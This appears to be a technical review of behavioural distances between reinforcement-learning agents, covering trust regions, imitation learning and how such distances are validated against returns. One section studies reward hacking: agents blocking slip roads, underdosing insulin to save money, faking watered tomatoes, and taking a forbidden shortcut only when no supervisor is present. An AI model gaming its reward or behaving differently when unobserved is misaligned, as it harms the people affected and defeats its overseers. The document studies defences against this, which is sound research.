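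In mathematical terms, many combinations of trajectory and step lead to the same state s. Let pᵢ be the probability of the i-th such combination under the first agent, and qᵢ its probability under the second. The log-sum inequality gives

Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≥ (Σᵢ pᵢ) × log(Σᵢ pᵢ/Σᵢ qᵢ).

Summing the left-hand side over all states gives the KL divergence between trajectories, and summing the right-hand side gives the KL divergence between visitation distributions. Ke and colleagues prove the same result for a family of divergences that includes total variation and Jensen–Shannon, and for occupancy measures as well as visitation distributions.

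In the two-room example with ten-step episodes and no discount, the left-going agent goes left with probability 1 and the coin-tosser with probability ½. The KL divergence between their actions in the start state is log 2, or 0.69. If the agents act alike inside the rooms, the average over all ten steps is 0.069, and ten times that is the trajectory divergence, 0.69. The divergence between the visitation distributions is 0.62, as calculated earlier. It is smaller because one step in ten is the start state, which both agents visit equally often, so that step doesn't help tell them apart.

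Comparing only the states agents visit can hide large differences in their actions. If two agents press different buttons that have no effect, the divergence between their state visitation distributions is zero, even though the divergence between their trajectories, which include actions, is infinite.

The occupancy measure lies between the visitation distribution and the full trajectory. Since ρ(s, a) = d(s) × π(a | s), the logarithm of the ratio between two occupancy measures splits into a part for states and a part for actions. Averaging over the first agent's visits gives

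KL(ρ ‖ ρ′) = KL(d ‖ d′) + Σₛ d(s) KL(π(· | s) ‖ π′(· | s)).

The KL divergence between occupancy measures is thus the sum of the state-based and action-based comparisons. In the example, this sum is 0.62 + 0.07 = 0.69, so the occupancy measures contain all the evidence that the full trajectories do.

These results partly rebut the objection that comparing actions reveals little about behaviour. If the average KL divergence between two agents' action distributions is zero over the states one of them visits, their trajectories have the same distribution, and so do their state visits. A state-based distance of zero does not imply that the agents choose the same actions.

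However, KL measures how easily an observer could tell the agents apart, not how much their behaviour matters. The idle footballer's actions are part of the trajectory, so changing them still makes the divergence large. If two deterministic policies choose different actions in any state the first agent visits, the divergence is infinite, whether the difference takes an agent through a doorway or has no effect.

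Because of the factor H, a small average divergence per step can also add up to a large one over a whole trajectory. Behaviour cloning, a simple method of imitation, trains a network to predict the actions an expert took in recorded states. Ke and colleagues show that this minimises the KL divergence from the expert's trajectories to the learner's. An average of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps, which makes a typical expert trajectory about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely under the expert as under the learner. Once the learner's errors take it into states the expert never visited, it has no recorded actions to imitate.

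Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) compares occupancy measures. It trains a discriminator to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and trains the learner to make the pairs harder to distinguish. Ke and colleagues note that GAIL seems to outperform behaviour cloning in a range of simulated environments, although training it takes more resources.

### Limiting how much one update changes an agent

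Training algorithms use these distances to keep a new policy close to the old one. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) and PPO improve a policy with data that its previous version collected. They estimate how well the new policy would do if it visited each state as often as the old one did but acted differently there. This estimate is reliable only while the two policies visit states in similar proportions. The trust region is the set of policies for which the algorithm relies on the estimate.

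TRPO limits the average KL divergence between the old and new actions, and PPO limits changes in the probabilities of the actions taken. Touati and colleagues argue that limiting the change in visits directly would be better. The error in the estimated return depends on the distance between the visitation distributions. Replacing that distance with an average action distance introduces a factor of γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at a discount of 0.99. They therefore expect action-based limits to cause instability and premature convergence in tasks with long horizons.

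The difficulty is that nobody knows which states the new policy will visit until it runs. Touati and colleagues avoid running it by rewriting the divergence between the occupancy measures. Part of the calculation is the average of some function f(s, a) over the new policy's occupancy measure. They define a second function g(s, a) as the discounted sum of f from that pair onwards:

g(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ × E g(s′, a′),

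where s′ is the next state and a′ is the new policy's action there. The average they need is then 1 − γ times the average of g over the starting states and the new policy's first actions. The other terms require only transitions that the old policy has already recorded. A second neural network learns g, and the resulting penalty is added to PPO. Touati and colleagues report that this can improve stability and final performance on high-dimensional control tasks.

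The extra factor in the theory describes a worst case, so it does not show that an action-based limit will do worse in any particular task. Kanervisto and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit in an environment they call "dangerous path", which they designed to resemble the doorway. It is a five-dimensional grid with five actions. In each cell, one action moves the agent forward and earns a reward of 1, two send it back to the start, and two do nothing. These roles are assigned at random in every cell. An episode lasts 25 steps, so the maximum return is 25.

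They removed PPO's usual limit. After every parameter update, they instead measured how far the policy had moved from the version that collected the data, and if the distance exceeded a threshold, they stopped updating and collected new data. They tried four versions:

- no limit;
- a limit on the largest total variation distance between the old and new actions in any of the collected states;
- a limit on the symmetric KL divergence between single Gaussians fitted to the visited states;
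- a limit on the distance between supervectors with four components.

For each kind of limit, they tried eight or nine thresholds and kept the one with the best learning curve. They then compared the versions over 50 repetitions. The action-based limit suited the task best, and both state-based limits did better than no limit. Of these two, supervectors led to quick progress followed by a decline, while the single Gaussian led to slower progress but a higher score.

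This result is notable because Kanervisto and colleagues had built the environment around a weakness of action-based distances. But several details of the experiment favoured those distances. The discount was zero, so the training objective in each cell was the immediate reward and did not depend on where an action led. The action-based limit also used the largest change in any state instead of an average, so a change at a single doorway counted in full and was not diluted as in the two-room example. The state-based distances were probably noisy, because they came from only five short episodes per policy.

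Each check of a state-based limit also required new episodes, while the action-based limit reused the data already collected. Kanervisto and colleagues concluded that state-based distances are not yet practical inside the training loop. Standard PPO scored above 10, notably higher than any of the four versions. They attributed this to PPO making more updates per batch of data (640 instead of 100) and to its limit being part of the training objective, where it guides the updates instead of just stopping them.

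The experiment is good evidence that an action-based limit can adequately control small updates. It provides little evidence about tasks with delayed consequences, or about which distance better describes the difference between two agents that have finished training.

### Keeping an agent close to a trusted policy

Delayed consequences matter more when training continues for a long time and the reward is imperfect. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies reward hacking, where an agent earns a high programmed reward (the proxy) but does badly at what its designer wanted (the true reward). In one simulation, a few automated cars help regulate traffic. The proxy is the average speed of all vehicles, and the true reward is based on commuting time. An agent trained on the proxy learns to block the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway then moves quickly, while the cars on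 the slip roads wait indefinitely.

A common defence is to start with a base policy that behaves acceptably, and to penalise the agent for moving away from it:

proxy return − λ × (distance from the base policy).

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues compared distances based on actions, on states, and on state-action pairs.

A simulation of blood glucose control, in which an agent gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes, shows why the choice matters. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. An agent trained on the proxy with an action-based penalty gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Its actions stay close to the base policy's, but the small differences accumulate until typical glucose levels are far outside the healthy range. Comparing the states visited shows this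 change clearly.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee for penalties on occupancy measures. It uses the χ² divergence, which is the sum of (ρ − ρ₀)²/ρ₀ over all pairs of state and action, where ρ₀ is the base policy's occupancy measure. If r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the pairs the base policy visits, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))/r.

Each gain is the change in average reward per step relative to the base policy, divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The agent must not visit any pair that the base policy never visits.

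The proof splits the proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and a remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. When an agent changes its occupancy measure, the average of any quantity changes by at most that quantity's standard deviation times √χ², so the remainder can contribute at most √(1 − r²) × √χ² to the proxy gain. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4 with the same proxy gain, the lower limit is −0.25, which doesn't guarantee an improvement.

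Laidlaw and colleagues prove that action-based penalties offer no comparable guarantee. For almost any form of such penalty, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised objective while lowering the true reward. But the guarantee for occupancy measures doesn't always help either, because in some environments no policy can raise the lower limit above zero, even though some policies would improve both rewards.

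They then used PPO to train agents with each kind of penalty, and a discriminator to estimate the distances between occupancy measures. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds for the χ² penalties, with the best value of λ for each.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
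| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| Penalty on state-action pairs | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The penalty on state-action pairs did better than the penalty on actions in all four environments. As a share of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward, the difference was greatest for tomato watering, where the action penalty closed only 14% of the gap and the state-action penalty did better than training on the true reward. For glucose, the state-action penalty closed about 86% of the gap, while the action penalty brought no improvement. In the traffic simulation, the action penalty did nearly as well as the state-action penalty, closing 73% of the gap compared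 with 84%. In the pandemic simulation, where the agent sets the level of lockdown, every penalty closed less than half of the gap.

These results don't clearly favor either states or actions. A penalty on states alone did better than one on actions in three environments, but in the traffic simulation it barely improved on the base policy. When Laidlaw and colleagues used KL instead of χ², the penalty on state-action pairs again did better than the one on actions in every environment. In the traffic simulation, the state and action penalties had almost equal medians, but runs with the state penalty varied enormously. The method with the most consistent advantage therefore uses both states and actions.

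Choosing the best λ also requires the true reward, which a designer doesn't have in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties on occupancy measures worked over a wider range of λ than penalties on actions, so choosing λ with the true reward probably doesn't explain the advantage of occupancy measures.

They also trained a language model on a reward learned from human preferences. The two approaches are equivalent in this setting because the model receives a prompt, gives one response, and the episode ends. If we treat the whole response as a single action, the prompt is the only state, and the model has no influence over it. The state visitation distributions are therefore identical, and only the action term in the formula for KL(ρ ‖ ρ′) remains. This no longer holds when a model is trained over several turns of conversation, because its earlier responses affect the states that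 follow.

### When no penalty strength works

A better distance does not guarantee that a penalty can separate good changes from bad ones. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four grid worlds, each of which offers a way to earn reward without doing the intended task:

- In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but pressing a cell at the bottom earns an extra reward and leads the agent to move the box down.
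- In Absent Supervisor, the shortest path crosses a forbidden cell, and the agent pays a penalty for this only when a supervisor is present.
- In Tomato Watering, stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds, but a switch makes rocks pay ten times as much as diamonds.

They trained three policies for each grid world. Frozen is a cautious policy that learned in a version without the loophole and then stopped learning. Hacking learned from the observed reward, and Oracle learned from the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues then asked whether any λ above zero gives Oracle a higher score than both of the others, where the score is

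observed return − λ × (distance from Frozen's occupancy measure).

Let J be a policy's observed return and D its distance from Frozen. Oracle scores higher than Frozen if λ is less than (J_Oracle − J_Frozen)/D_Oracle. If Hacking is further from Frozen than Oracle is, Oracle scores higher than Hacking if λ is greater than (J_Hacking − J_Oracle)/(D_Hacking − D_Oracle). When Hacking earns the highest observed return, some λ satisfies both conditions only if Oracle gains more observed return over Frozen per unit of distance than Hacking does.

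For example, suppose Frozen has a return of 1, Oracle has a return of 3 at a distance of 2, and Hacking has a return of 10 at a distance of 3. Per unit of distance, Oracle gains 1 over Frozen and Hacking gains 3. Oracle scores higher than Frozen only if λ is below 1, and higher than Hacking only if λ is above 7. No λ meets both conditions, so a weak penalty favours Hacking, a strong one favours Frozen, and none favours Oracle.

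Opryshko and colleagues made the policies partly random, either by choosing actions with probabilities based on their estimated values (softmax) or by taking a random action 5% of the time. They estimated the occupancy measures from 1,000 episodes per policy. The table shows the percentage of ten seeds for which a suitable λ exists.

| Source of randomness | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
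|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random actions | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random actions | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A suitable λ exists in about a quarter of all cases, and never in Rocks and Diamonds. Even these figures overstate what a designer could achieve, who would have to choose one value of λ in advance, because they allow λ to differ between seeds. The results also depend heavily on how the policies were made random. In Box Moving, changing only the source of randomness raises the share for √χ² from 0% to 60%.

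The test ranks three finished policies and does not train an agent with the penalty. An agent trained that way might find a fourth policy that improves on Frozen without exploiting the loophole, even if it performs worse than Oracle. This may help explain why Laidlaw and colleagues got a different result, with penalties on occupancy measures working very well in another version of the tomato-watering task. The two papers also use different base policies. Opryshko and colleagues present the test as an argument for their own method, which needs no reference policy and rejects individual experiences that it predicts would mislead the agent.

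They did not test action-based penalties, but the algebra is the same for any distance D. Replacing states with actions would help only if it brought Oracle closer to Frozen relative to Hacking. In Absent Supervisor, for instance, an agent that takes the forbidden shortcut may differ from a cautious one in only a few choices, so a distance that averages over actions could make the shortcut look minor.

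## Do behavioural distances agree with differences in return, and should they?

One can check a behavioural distance by hand for agents in a small grid, but nobody knows the true distance between neural networks that control a robot, so anyone who proposes an estimator for them needs other evidence that it works. The return is the easiest thing to check against. Several researchers treat large estimated distances between agents with very different returns as evidence that an estimator works, but this is only partly justified.

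### The validation by Kanervisto and colleagues

Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki published the fullest test of state-based distances in *Policy Supervectors* (2020) and its revised version, *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*. They trained three agents with PPO on each of five tasks from Gym, a standard library of environments: Pendulum, CartPole, Acrobot, LunarLander and BipedalWalker. For each agent, they computed the distances between its 100 checkpoints from the random subsets of 10 to 100 episodes described earlier, with three repetitions for each subset size.

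The revised version uses three measures to judge an estimator:

- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a distance over the three repetitions, divided by its mean. If the repetitions put two checkpoints 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 apart, it is 10%.
- The relative distance error takes one repetition with 100 episodes as the reference and computes |d − d_ref|/d_ref for the others.
- The Pearson correlation compares the distances with the return gaps, pair by pair. It is 1 if the distance rises in a straight line with the return gap, and 0 if there is no linear relation.

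Multiplying every distance by a constant changes none of these measures, so they can compare estimators with different units. But rescaling the distances nonlinearly can change the correlation. Total variation cannot exceed 1, while the supervector distance is a squared quantity with no upper limit, so two estimators that rank all pairs identically can still get different correlations. A rank correlation would avoid this.

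Supervectors needed fewer episodes than the single Gaussian and the discriminators to produce stable distances. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend about 100 episodes per policy as a starting point. The paper plots the correlations but doesn't give their values.

Two of the three measures test whether an estimator is consistent, not whether it is correct. The reference distance comes from the same estimator, so an estimator that settles on a wrong value still has a small error. An estimator that gave a distance of 1 for every pair would score perfectly on both measures. Only the correlation with the return gap compares the distances with something outside the estimator.

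The first version of the paper checked distances against returns differently, counting two policies as different if their average returns differed by more than 25% of the task's range. It divided the mean distance over all pairs by the mean distance over the different pairs. This ratio was below 1, as hoped, unless the mixture had too many components for the amount of data. But in LunarLander the ratio doubled when the number of components rose from one or two to 64, so the 64-component mixture, which gave the steadiest distances, was worse at separating policies with different returns. One possible reason is the weakness of supervectors described earlier, since a fine mixture can miss a shift of time between regions even when a coarse one registers it.

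### A correct distance can disagree with the returns

A large distance guarantees nothing about the return gap, so even an exact distance can correlate negatively with the return gaps. Suppose three agents start in room 1 and can move to any of four rooms at each step. Rooms 1 and 2 give a reward of 1 per step, rooms 3 and 4 give none, and the discount is 0.95, so the highest possible return is 20.

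| Agent | Room 1 (pays) | Room 2 (pays) | Room 3 | Room 4 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 4 |

The return gap between two agents can be at most 20 times their total variation distance:

| Pair | Return gap | Total variation distance | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.9 | 18 |
| A and C | 6 | 0.3 | 6 |
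| B and C | 6 | 0.8 | 16 |

No pair breaks its limit, yet the correlation between return gap and distance is about −0.63. The distances are also sensible, since A and C spend nearly all their time in the same two rooms, while A and B are hardly ever in the same place. The ratio from the first version of the paper fails here too. It is 1.2 instead of below 1, because the mean distance is 0.67 over all pairs and 0.55 over the two pairs with different returns.

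If estimators of behavioural distance were ranked by their correlation with differences in return, the difference in return itself would rank first, because it correlates perfectly with itself. An estimator with a nearly perfect correlation would add almost no information to the returns, and people measure behaviour to find differences that don't show up in the returns.

Kanervisto and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that reward in these tasks is tied to the states the agent visits. They also acknowledge that a substantial difference in reward proves that two policies behave differently, but not by how much. Their argument works well for Pendulum, where the reward depends almost entirely on the pendulum's angle and speed. Agents with very different returns there must visit different states, so an estimator that misses the difference is wrong. But agents with equal returns may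 also visit different states, which would lower the correlation.

CartPole fits the defence less well. It gives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls, whatever the state, so the return is the length of the episode. The share of visits each state receives does not record that length. A policy that drops the pole after 50 steps probably spends a larger share of its time with the pole tilted than one that balances it for 500, but the reward does not determine how much larger.

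A fairer test would ignore pairs with equal returns and look only for violations, meaning pairs with a large return gap and a distance too small to allow it. It would flag the left-going and right-going agents, whose supervector distance is zero even though their returns are 9 and 0 when only the left room gives reward.

Another option is to score the same recorded visits with many invented reward functions and check whether pairs of agents that are far apart differ on at least some of them. Agents A and B above have equal returns, but if rooms 1 and 3 gave the reward instead, their returns would be 20 and 2, a difference of 18, which is the largest possible at their distance.

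Distances between reward functions can do better in this respect. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a distance called EPIC, which gives an upper bound on how much the policies produced by two reward functions can differ in performance. A later family, the STARC metrics, also gives a lower bound, so a large distance implies a large difference in performance. A distance between policies cannot give such a lower bound for a single fixed reward if it is above zero for policies that earn the same return.

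### How much evidence is in 4,950 pairs?

The correlation also has two statistical problems, both because each of the 100 checkpoints belongs to 99 of the 4,950 pairs. First, one checkpoint with an odd gait and a low return adds 99 pairs with a large distance and a large return gap. Second, the pairs are not independent, so a standard error that assumes independence is invalid. It would put a correlation of 0.05 about 3.5 standard errors from zero, which would look like strong evidence. One can instead repeatedly shuffle the 100 returns among the checkpoints, recompute the return gaps and the correlation, and count how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the original.

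When all the checkpoints come from one training run, a behavioural distance can correlate with differences in return simply because behaviour and return both change with training time. Suppose the return rises by one point from each checkpoint to the next. The number of places separating two checkpoints in the sequence then equals their difference in return, so using that number as the distance gives a correlation of 1, although it contains no information about behaviour. Shuffling the checkpoints does not remove the problem, because it destroys the order that produces the correlation.

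An estimator's correlation counts as evidence only if it beats this baseline. Researchers could compare only pairs equally far apart in training, or only checkpoints from different runs at the same stage. With three runs per task, the second approach leaves three pairs at each stage, which shows how few independent agents the experiment contains.

### How the choice of states changes the correlation

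In *Understanding the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Stork, Zaefferer and colleagues (2020) also correlated behavioural distances with differences in reward, but they compared actions. They evolved neural networks for two tasks, producing 43 distinct agents for a maze with 22 positions and 3,648 for balancing a pendulum on a moving cart. They used every fifteenth pendulum agent for the pairwise comparison. They computed the difference in actions over five sets of states.

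| States in which the actions are compared | Maze: correlation | Pendulum: correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all known states | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| All known states | 0.29 | – |
| States the best agent visited | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| States either agent of the pair visited | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| States one agent of the pair visited | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The agents and their rewards are the same in every row, but in the maze the correlation ranges from 0.27 to 0.72. Stork and colleagues attribute the low values to states that an agent never visits, where its actions are more or less random. Even one of the two best maze agents would run into a wall if placed in certain squares. This is a good reason to leave such states out, but Stork and colleagues also treat a higher correlation as better. Choosing states by that standard favours whichever description of behaviour most resembles the reward.

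For some pairs of agents in the maze, the behavioural distance is larger or smaller than their difference in reward would suggest. The two best agents have equal rewards, yet their behavioural distance is 5 over all squares and 2 over the squares that at least one of them visited. The distance over visited squares between one of them and the agent ranked thirteenth is only 1, meaning that they choose different actions on just one of those squares.

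Stork and colleagues also compared each pendulum agent with just the best one, using the states that either had visited, and found a correlation of 0.70 between an agent's rank and its distance from the best agent. Distances to an optimal policy are easier to interpret than distances between arbitrary pairs, because any difference in return is then a shortfall from the optimum. Nkhumise and colleagues prove that the total shortfall over a training run is at most a constant times the sum of the Wasserstein distances to the optimal policy, provided the reward changes smoothly. An agent near the optimal policy must therefore do well, but one far from it may do just as well by visiting different states.

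### Agents whose differences are known in advance

Imitation offers a way to test a behavioural distance without using returns. If behaviour cloning works, the copy should behave more like the expert as training proceeds, so a good distance between them should shrink. Kanervisto and colleagues trained five expert agents on LunarLander and five on a harder version of BipedalWalker, and recorded ten episodes from each. They trained a copy of each expert in 50 passes over this data, saved the copy after every pass, and then recorded 100 new episodes from each saved copy and each expert.

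The copy's supervector distance to the expert fell during training. The correlation between this distance and the copy's return averaged −0.465 across the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.297. One would expect a negative correlation, since a copy closer to the expert should earn more. The average is about five standard errors from zero, but the correlation's strength varied widely between runs.

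The falling distance is better evidence than the correlation. Behaviour cloning does not minimise the distance directly, because it fits only the expert's actions, while the distance compares the states each agent reaches when it runs on its own. Return and distance both change during training, so they could correlate for that reason alone.

Researchers can also build agents that differ in known ways and test whether a distance identifies them. Lin, Chiu and Wu (2021), in *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization*, programmed 25 drivers for a racing game, combining five target speeds with five levels of random noise in the steering and acceleration. They recorded each driver twice, split the recordings into two sets with one per driver, and matched each recording in one set to the nearest in the other. A match was correct if both recordings came from the same driver.

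A neural network sorts the game screens into discrete states, and the distance between two players is the average difference between their actions in the states they share. Matching recordings to drivers by this distance was correct for 70% of recordings across all 25 drivers, compared with 4% for guessing. Accuracy was 91% among drivers with the same noise and five different speeds, and 81% among those with the same speed and five noise levels.

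A distance computed from the screens alone identified 28% of recordings by speed and 23% by noise, little better than the 20% expected from guessing in these smaller tests. This is the most direct evidence against state-based distances among these tests, and Lin and colleagues attribute it to the absence of actions. But their method, borrowed from image generation, fits a single Gaussian to a network's summary of the screens, so a more flexible estimator might have done better. The drivers also followed the same track and differed mainly in how they controlled the car.

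Lin and colleagues repeated the test in another racing game with six people who each kept to a consistent style. The combined distance identified 93% of recordings by how the players used a speed boost, and over 99% by where they drove or how they took corners. It also distinguished 20 trained agents on each of seven Atari games with 80% to 99% accuracy, although the 20 included five training runs of each algorithm. *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games* (2024) extends the method by sorting the screens at several levels of detail at once, which can improve accuracy.

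Identification is a useful test because it does not involve returns. But it checks only part of what a distance should do, since a distance that is 0 between recordings of the same agent and 1 between recordings of different agents would score perfectly. The drivers' target speeds allow a stricter test, because the driver set to 60 should be closer to the one set to 65 than to the one set to 80.

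### Disagreement as a finding

In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) treat disagreement between behaviour and return as information about the task. They study agents with several objectives, each with its own return. In their test worlds, a submarine must balance a treasure's value against the time it takes to reach it. One world has treasures on both sides of the start, placed so that policies with similar returns may go in opposite directions. In the other, the treasures lie along a smooth curve, and policies with similar returns take similar routes.

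Mone and colleagues use a neural network to turn each episode, recorded as a sequence of states and actions, into three numbers, and they represent a policy by the average of these over 50 episodes. They then compare each policy's two nearest neighbours in behaviour with its two nearest in return. The trustworthiness score is low if policies that behave alike have very different returns, and the continuity score is low if policies with similar returns behave very differently. Both are close to 1 when the neighbours agree.

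| Environment | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Treasures on both sides, hand-made description | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Treasures on both sides, learned description | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Treasures along a curve, hand-made description | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Treasures along a curve, learned description | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Half-cheetah, two objectives | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 0.945 | 0.951 |

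Kanervisto and colleagues would count low agreement against the estimator, whereas Mone and colleagues conclude that the returns summarise the policies poorly. Either conclusion could be right, and the agreement score alone is not enough to tell which. The submarine worlds help because the right description is obvious there, namely how far the submarine goes left or right and how far down. The learned description gives nearly the same scores as this one, so the disagreement in the first world comes from the task rather than from the learned description.

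The learned distances still contain errors. In the world with the curve, each policy should be equally far from the next, but the measured distances ranged from about 0.2 to 0.55. For the simulated robots, distances and differences in return agreed well overall, but not for every pair of policies. Mone and colleagues found several neighbouring hopper policies that were close in return and far apart in behaviour, and watched five episodes of each. One policy lunged forward with large, abrupt movements, while the next stayed more upright and moved smoothly. The half-cheetah policies they picked out were hard to tell apart by eye, and the measured distances between them were also much smaller.

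This inspection supports the method, but it is weaker than a blind test in which people compare pairs without knowing which were flagged. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a similar visual check of a method that makes separate training runs produce more similar policies. The method reduced the measured distance between the policies' actions. On the half-cheetah, all the policies trained with it opened with the same wide jump, while those trained without it moved in visibly different ways.

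There are few validations from 2025 and 2026, and none tests a distance based only on visited states. Mone and colleagues include actions in their description, and the half-cheetah comparison uses actions alone. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) tests whether distances between rewards can match agents to reward functions inferred from their behaviour.

### Comparison with human play

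Besides the return, agents can be judged by how closely their play resembles people's. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) compared agents with recorded human play on three Atari games and a wood-gathering task in Minecraft. They shrank each screen to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, and measured human similarity as the number of distinct images seen by both the agent and the people, divided by the number seen by either. They did not compare actions, because the agents' version of the Atari games sometimes repeated the previous action and the people's version did not.

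Across 26 combinations of agent and environment, similarity to human behaviour had a correlation of 0.67 with task reward and 0.89 with a measure of how widely and evenly an agent spread its visits over different images. Matusch and colleagues conclude that this kind of exploration is a better guide to human-like behaviour than reward.

Human similarity was strongly related to reward in only half of the environments. In Seaquest, an agent trained by PPO on the game's score earned about five times as much reward per step as one that acted at random, but its human similarity was about half as high (0.0015 compared with 0.0031). Calculated from the published values, the correlation in Seaquest is about 0.37 across seven agents. It falls to about 0.07 without the agent that never did anything, which came last on both measures.

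The similarity measure is crude because it ignores how much time an agent or person spends on each image, and because an agent's record covers its whole training rather than one finished policy. Each agent's record on an Atari game contains 100 million images and the human record contains about 250,000, so even the highest similarity in the three games was below 0.04. Matusch and colleagues also note that they don't know what instructions the players received, and people told to explore would set a different standard from people told to score points.

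Similarity to people is not always the right target either. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) tests simulated people as partners for training robots, and finds that measures of a simulation's quality, including its similarity to human data, do not reliably show how useful it is for training. In a motorway task, policies trained with simulations learned from data still performed fairly well when tested with rule-based ones, while policies trained with rule-based simulations generally did worse when tested with learned ones. The pattern was different in the second task.

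## What do the distances show about how an agent changes during training?

Researchers who save checkpoints during training can measure the distance between any two of the saved policies. For an agent that learns by imitating an expert, they can track how its distance to the expert falls. An agent that learns from reward has no expert to approach, so researchers have looked at how its checkpoints are positioned relative to one another and how far the policy moves between them.

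### Maps of 30,000 policies

Kanervisto and colleagues compared four training algorithms on the same five Gym tasks as in their validation experiment. PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic) each adjust a single policy towards higher return, but only PPO limits the size of its updates. The other two are evolutionary methods, which test many candidates at once. NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies) mutates networks, including their wiring, and keeps those that score well. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws its candidates' parameters from a Gaussian distribution, then shifts the distribution towards the best candidates.

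For each task they trained five agents with PPO and five with A2C, and saved 500 checkpoints per run. They ran NEAT and CMA-ES once each and saved a quarter of the candidates in every tenth generation. This gave about 30,000 policies. They computed a supervector for each policy and plotted each task's policies as points on a plane using t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding).

As Kanervisto and colleagues expected, the evolutionary methods covered wide areas of the maps, and PPO and A2C covered smaller ones. In more complicated tasks, such as BipedalWalker, the PPO runs formed narrow trails, while the A2C runs formed small clouds. The researchers take the trails as a sign that PPO's limit on updates keeps successive policies similar, whereas an A2C update may change behaviour considerably.

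How much of this we can believe depends on how t-SNE works. For each point i, it gives every other point j a weight of exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²), where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It chooses the width σᵢ separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points on a plane so that weights computed in a similar way from distances on the plane match the original ones as closely as possible. It measures the fit with a KL divergence, which heavily penalises separating close neighbours but only lightly penalises putting distant points side by side.

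A t-SNE plot is therefore fairly good evidence about which policies are close neighbours, but poor evidence about how spread out a group is. Because σᵢ adapts to each point's surroundings, the method expands tight groups and shrinks loose ones, so two clouds of equal area may differ greatly in their true spread. The gaps between clouds are unreliable for the same reason. A group with more points also tends to take up more room.

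The last problem matters here because an evolutionary run contributes a whole population. In BipedalWalker, NEAT had 192 candidates in each of 1,024 generations. Sampling a quarter of every tenth generation gives about 4,900 policies, compared with 500 from one PPO run. Many of the NEAT policies are random mutations that the algorithm tried and discarded, while the PPO policies are versions of the single policy it was improving. CMA-ES stopped when its scores no longer improved, which made its clouds smaller. A fairer test would take one policy per generation, such as the best candidate, and compare the average distances within each run without using a map.

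The contrast between trails and clouds is more trustworthy because it concerns neighbouring points, but the trails may partly reflect how often the two algorithms update. Under the published settings, PPO in BipedalWalker collects 32,768 steps of experience before each round of updates, so a run of 5 million steps has only about 150 rounds. If the 500 checkpoints were evenly spaced, about three in a row would be copies of one policy. A2C updates every 80 steps, so it would update 125 times between checkpoints.

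### Distance travelled and PPO's clip ratio

Changing the limit within PPO is a better test of what the limit does. PPO divides the new probability of each recorded action by the old one, and its training objective does not improve further when this ratio moves below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε. The clip ratio, ε, is commonly 0.2. When ε is 1 or more, the lower limit has no effect, because the ratio of probabilities cannot be negative.

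Kanervisto and colleagues trained five PPO agents at each of eleven clip ratios, saved 50 checkpoints per run, and added up the supervector distances between successive checkpoints. These are the average totals for some of the clip ratios, and for A2C:

| Clip ratio | BipedalWalker | LunarLander | Acrobot | CartPole | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.6 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 1.3 |
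| 0.5 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 2.6 | 15.3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 2.6 | 14.0 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 21.5 | 2.8 | 14.9 | 4.5 |
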